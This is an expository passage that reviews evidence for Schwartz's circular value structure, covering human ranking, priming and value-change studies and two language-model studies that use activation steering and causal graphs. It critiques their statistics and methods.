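The table shows how many places each quadrant moved on average. Positive numbers mean that the values became more important.

| Quadrant promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 2.34 | -2.60 | -0.13 | 0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | -2.49 | 2.33 | 0.12 | -0.31 |
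| Openness | -0.30 | -0.49 | 2.40 | -1.76 |
| Conservation | 0.21 | -0.59 | -2.17 | 2.74 |
| None (control) | -0.06 | -0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

In every experimental group, the promoted quadrant rose, the opposite one fell by a similar amount, and the other two did not differ significantly from the control group.

Some values in a ranking have to fall if others rise, but here the fall was uneven. Self-enhancement, the opposite quadrant, fell by 2.60 places, while the two neighbouring quadrants hardly moved. If the students had made room for the rise of 2.34 places evenly, each of the three would have fallen by about 0.78. The students did not copy this pattern from the invented ranking, which put all three quadrants at about the same level.

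The rise in similar values is less convincing because the explanation for self-transcendence included tolerating people with different ways of life, which nearly describes "broad-minded", one of the values in the second list. The explanation did not mention wealth or authority, so the fall in those two values is better evidence of a conflict.

Some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted, although only nine voiced suspicion, and the researchers excluded those nine. The second ranking came straight after the manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes last. It also can't test the order of values within a quadrant, so it can't distinguish a circle from two crossed axes.

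### Reminding people of a value

In four further experiments, Maio and colleagues tried to activate values without changing them, a technique called *priming*. Students unscrambled sentences or memorised lists containing words for one value, words for an opposing value, or neutral words such as names of furniture. The researchers then measured behaviour.

In one experiment, students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, and scored up to 4 points depending on how early they used wipes or asked for a new pen. In another, they answered quiz questions and, for the ones they couldn't answer, said which answers they would like to learn. The last experiment used a word puzzle and a request to volunteer for unpaid research.

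| Behaviour | Value it should express | That value primed | Neutral words | Opposing value primed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying one's faults | Tradition (less denial) | 109.6 | 116.6 | 121.4 |
| Cleaning up early | Security | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.30 |
| Wanting to know quiz answers | Self-direction | .46 | .36 | .24 |
| Finding words in a puzzle | Achievement | .71 | -.17 | -.54 |
| Volunteering time | Benevolence | .85 | -.13 | -.73 |

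The last two rows are in standard deviations from the overall average. All five rows follow the predicted order. However, the circular model's distinctive prediction is that priming a value weakens behaviour that expresses the opposite value. Compared with neutral words, this effect was significant in only two of the five rows (denying faults and volunteering). In the other three, the p-values were .07 or .08.

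The behaviour is sometimes only loosely related to the value. The words for tradition included "humble" and "moderate", and the refined theory treats humility as a separate value, so the result for denying faults may be weak evidence about tradition. The effect also appeared only when students compared themselves with others on bad traits, not on good ones. The experiments on cleaning and curiosity had only about 20 people per group. Larger replications of other well-known priming effects on behaviour have often failed, so these results are much weaker evidence than the experiment on rankings.

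### Values that change together over time

In the four studies reported in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (2009), Bardi, Lee and colleagues measured the same people's values twice without trying to change them. They subtracted the first score for each value from the second, then analysed these changes the way other researchers analyse the value scores themselves.

| Participants | Time between measurements | Variance explained by two dimensions | Stress, free map | Stress, map forced into quadrants |
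|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils in and near Germany | 9 months | 36% | .068 | .074 |
| 129 British students | 1 year | 36% | .17 | .19 |
| 119 British students | 3 months | 33% | .15 | .23 |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 33% | .09 | .12 |

The last two columns compare a scaling map that could take any shape with one that had to keep the values of each quadrant together. The restriction can only raise the stress (the misfit between map and data). In three studies the increase was small, so the changes fit the quadrants about as well as they fit any two-dimensional map. In the three-month study, the changes fit the quadrants less well.

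Two dimensions would explain some of the variance even if people's centred changes were unrelated. By a rough calculation, they would explain about 26% among the 811 pupils and around 30% in the smaller samples. The 36% found among the pupils is clearly higher, but the 33% in the three-month study could easily be due to chance.

The order of the changes around the circle is better evidence. Among the pupils, it matched the theory except that two pairs of neighbouring values were swapped. One pair was universalism and benevolence, which were also swapped in both student samples, as they are in many surveys. The order deviated more from the theory in the smaller samples. In the three-month study, students who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less (r = -.26), although the two are neighbours. Among the adults, the part of universalism that concerns peace and justice changed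 together with security.

Three of the studies centred the scores, but as with Maio's rankings, centring doesn't determine which values fall when others rise. The more serious limit is that the researchers observed the changes rather than causing them. Starting university, for example, might raise stimulation and self-direction without either affecting the other.

Bardi and colleagues think inner conflict keeps value changes consistent with the usual structure. Someone who comes to care more about both obedience and independence will feel torn whenever a manager asks for something objectionable, and in time will probably come to care less about one of them. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues tested a related idea on 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures. They measured how well each person's values fitted the structure typical of the sample,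 and report that a poor fit came before change. This is consistent with the inner conflict explanation, but careless answers could have a similar effect, because they both lower the fit and make a person's scores jump from one survey to the next.

### Steering a model towards one value

Researchers can intervene on a language model more directly, by adding a value vector to its activations. Abootorabi and colleagues steered two base models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards each of 20 values in turn. Each time, they tested the model on the other 19 values and recorded how much more often it chose the value-aligned answer over the neutral one. This gave 380 effects for each steering method. They held back about 20 of the 200 examples per value for testing, so one changed answer moves a score by about 5 percentage points.

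Some vectors are strong and raise nearly everything, and some values are easy to raise whichever vector the researchers use. To remove both influences, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the row and column means from the table of effects. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| Steered towards | Security | Power | Stimulation | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 17 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
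| Achievement | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Self-direction | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| *Column mean* | 11 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

For each cell, subtract its row mean and its column mean, then add back the overall mean of 8, which both subtractions have removed. Conformity's effect on stimulation becomes 4 - 10 - 5 + 8 = -3. The whole table becomes:

| Steered towards | Security | Power | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 4 | -1 | -3 |
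| Achievement | -1 | 2 | -1 |
| Self-direction | -3 | -1 | 4 |

Every number in the first table is positive, so even steering towards conformity made the model choose more stimulation answers. The increase was smaller than one would expect from the strength of the vector and the ease of raising stimulation, which is why conformity now seems to harm stimulation. It also seems to help security, and self-direction shows the reverse pattern.

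Abootorabi and colleagues say that steering towards a value "suppresses opposing ones", but they report only the centred effects, which would hide a general rise in all values. Such a rise is quite possible. Many of the neutral answers are objections, so a vector may partly push the model towards agreeing with proposals of any kind. The results can show that opposing values gain less than neighbouring ones, but not that opposing values fall.

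### How the effects change with distance

To compare the effects with the predicted curve, the researchers averaged the centred effects at each distance from one to ten steps around the circle. Their decay score is the rank correlation between distance and average effect, with the sign reversed. It is 1 if the effect shrinks with every step and 0 if there is no trend.

| Methods | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
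|---|---|---|
| Based on activation differences | .33 to .83 | .43 to .99 |
| Optimised for behaviour | .08 to .20 | Negative |

The four methods based on activation differences all score higher than the three optimised for behaviour, and their vectors also fit the circle better. On Llama, after centring, the behaviour-optimised vectors tended to help distant values more than near ones.

With only ten averages, a low score is weak evidence, since roughly one random order in six would reach .33, the score for moving activations along a curve in Qwen. The highest scores are very unlikely to be chance, but they don't show that the effects are large, because the score uses only the order of the averages. They also don't show that the values form a circle rather than four groups. The earlier example of eight values in four plain clusters would get a perfect score, because its average similarities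 at one to four steps are .5, 0, -.5 and -1.

Stronger steering might also explain the difference between the two kinds of method. A vector that barely affects its target value is unlikely to affect neighbouring values consistently. On Llama, three of the methods based on activation differences raised the target value by 18 to 20 percentage points, compared with 6 to 7.5 for the behaviour-optimised methods.

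But differences in strength don't seem to fully explain the decay scores, because some methods that raised the target by similar amounts scored very differently. On Qwen, moving activations along a curve raised the target by 9.7 points and training a vector on the probability of answers raised it by 9.6, but their decay scores were .33 and .08. On Llama, the curve method raised the target by only 6.6 points, about as little as the behaviour-optimised methods, but it scored at least .43 while their scores were negative.

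Abootorabi and colleagues also asked what best predicts the transfer between values. They used a different score for this, multiplying each centred effect by the similarity the circle predicts for that pair of values and averaging the products. Across the seven methods and two models, this score had a rank correlation of .84 with how well the vectors fitted the circle and .78 with the gain on the target value.

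Fourteen cases are too few to distinguish .84 from .78. The 95% interval around the higher figure runs from roughly .56 to .95. The two predictors also have a rank correlation of .82 with each other across the same cases, and the cases are not independent because each method appears twice. On a score that uses the nested groups and ignores the size of the effects, the fit to the circle had a larger advantage (.18) over the gain, but the same limits apply.

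Some of the transfer follows from the geometry of the vectors. If the vectors for security and conformity have a cosine of .6, adding the security vector also moves the activation along the conformity direction, by .6 of the distance. The experiment is still useful because it shows that this movement affects which answers the model chooses.

Shared texts could also produce part of the pattern, because an argument used to build the security vector might reappear as a test question for conformity. The researchers repeated their analysis of the vectors with fewer shared texts, but they did not repeat the transfer experiment that way.

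### Causal graphs drawn from a model's answers

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* that the value structure of language models remains very different from that of people, despite the models' training.

The study tested two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I always be a happy person?" The questions covered 17 traits that a benchmark of psychological questionnaires lists as values. To create variation, the researchers ran the models with 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and also with no role. They ran each of these 101 conditions with 25 sparse autoencoder features, amplified one at a time, which produced 2,525 sets of scores.

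The researchers then applied the Peter–Clark algorithm, which is designed to infer causes from correlations. It starts by linking every pair of values, then removes a link if the two values are unrelated once other values are held constant. Suppose empathy and resilience go together only because understanding raises both. Among sets of answers with the same understanding score, they will be unrelated, so the algorithm removes the link between them. It then turns some of the remaining links into arrows from cause to effect. For example, if two values are each linked to a third, but are unrelated to each other until the third is held constant, both arrows should point to the third.

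To test the graphs, Kang and colleagues used 25 new roles and new questions. Whenever a role or feature changed the score for one value, they counted how many of the values downstream of it in the graph also changed, and how many of the others did. They compared this with a reference graph that GPT-4o had drawn on the basis of Schwartz's theory:

| Model and intervention | Downstream, own graph | Downstream, reference | Others, own graph | Others, reference |
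|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | .69 | .51 | .56 | .60 |
| Gemma, features | .57 | .43 | .51 | .53 |
| Llama, roles | .57 | .45 | .47 | .50 |
| Llama, features | .74 | .49 | .46 | .55 |

With the models' own graphs, the values expected to change did so more often than the rest, though sometimes only slightly (.57 against .51 for Gemma's features). With the reference graph, they changed less often than the rest in all four rows.

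The models' own graphs can predict side effects without identifying their causes. The algorithm normally assumes that nothing outside the graph affects two of the values in it, but a role can affect many values directly. On average, a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with about four for a feature. An arrow from empathy to understanding may therefore mean only that the same roles tend to change both.

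The count also ignores how easily each value changes. It includes any difference in a value's average score, so one different answer can be enough. If social cynicism shifts easily, a graph that places it downstream of every other value will look accurate. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract column means to remove this influence.

### A weak stand-in for Schwartz

The reference graph is a poor test of Schwartz's theory. GPT-4o generated causal links between values, but Schwartz's circle describes which values are compatible, not whether security causes conformity or the reverse. The prompt also told GPT-4o to use common sense and include as many relevant links as possible, so the graph partly reflects what GPT-4o rates as plausible.

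Most of the 17 items don't correspond to Schwartz's values either. Achievement does, and religious values resemble tradition, but the list also includes social cynicism, resilience and anxiety disorder. Schwartz's circle doesn't predict where an anxiety disorder belongs.

The comparison also didn't use answers from people. To show that the models' structure differs from the human one, the researchers would need people's answers to the same questions, analysed in the same way. A graph fitted to a model's own answers should predict that model better than a graph drawn without them, even if the model's values were organised exactly as people's are.

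Kang and colleagues also had Gemma and Llama draw causal graphs of their own values. These graphs predicted the models' answers no better than GPT-4o's graph did. A model's account of how its values relate can differ from how its answers change, although models this small may simply be bad at drawing such graphs.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The findings of the two studies are compatible, because they measured different things:

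| | Abootorabi and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 20, on Schwartz's circle | 17, mostly from other theories |
| Models | Base, 8 to 9 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, 2 and 8 billion |
| Intervention | A vector built for one value | A role, or a feature active on the words "your values" |
| What counts as an effect | More or less than the row and column means predict | Any change, up or down |
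| Comparison | Distance on the circle | A graph by GPT-4o |

The third and fourth rows matter most. Kang and colleagues' count of changed values ignores direction. If steering towards achievement raised power and lowered benevolence, as the circle predicts, the count would be the same as if it had lowered power and raised benevolence. A role also changes many values at once, so it doesn't show how raising one value affects the others.

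Abootorabi and colleagues ran their transfer experiment only on base models, while Kang and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones but didn't test the circle. This difference could also matter, because the vectors in Qwen3.5-9B fit the circle less well after instruction tuning, so a transfer experiment on the tuned version might find a weaker pattern. Neither study shows whether raising one value raises its neighbours and lowers its opposites in the instruction-tuned models that people talk to.
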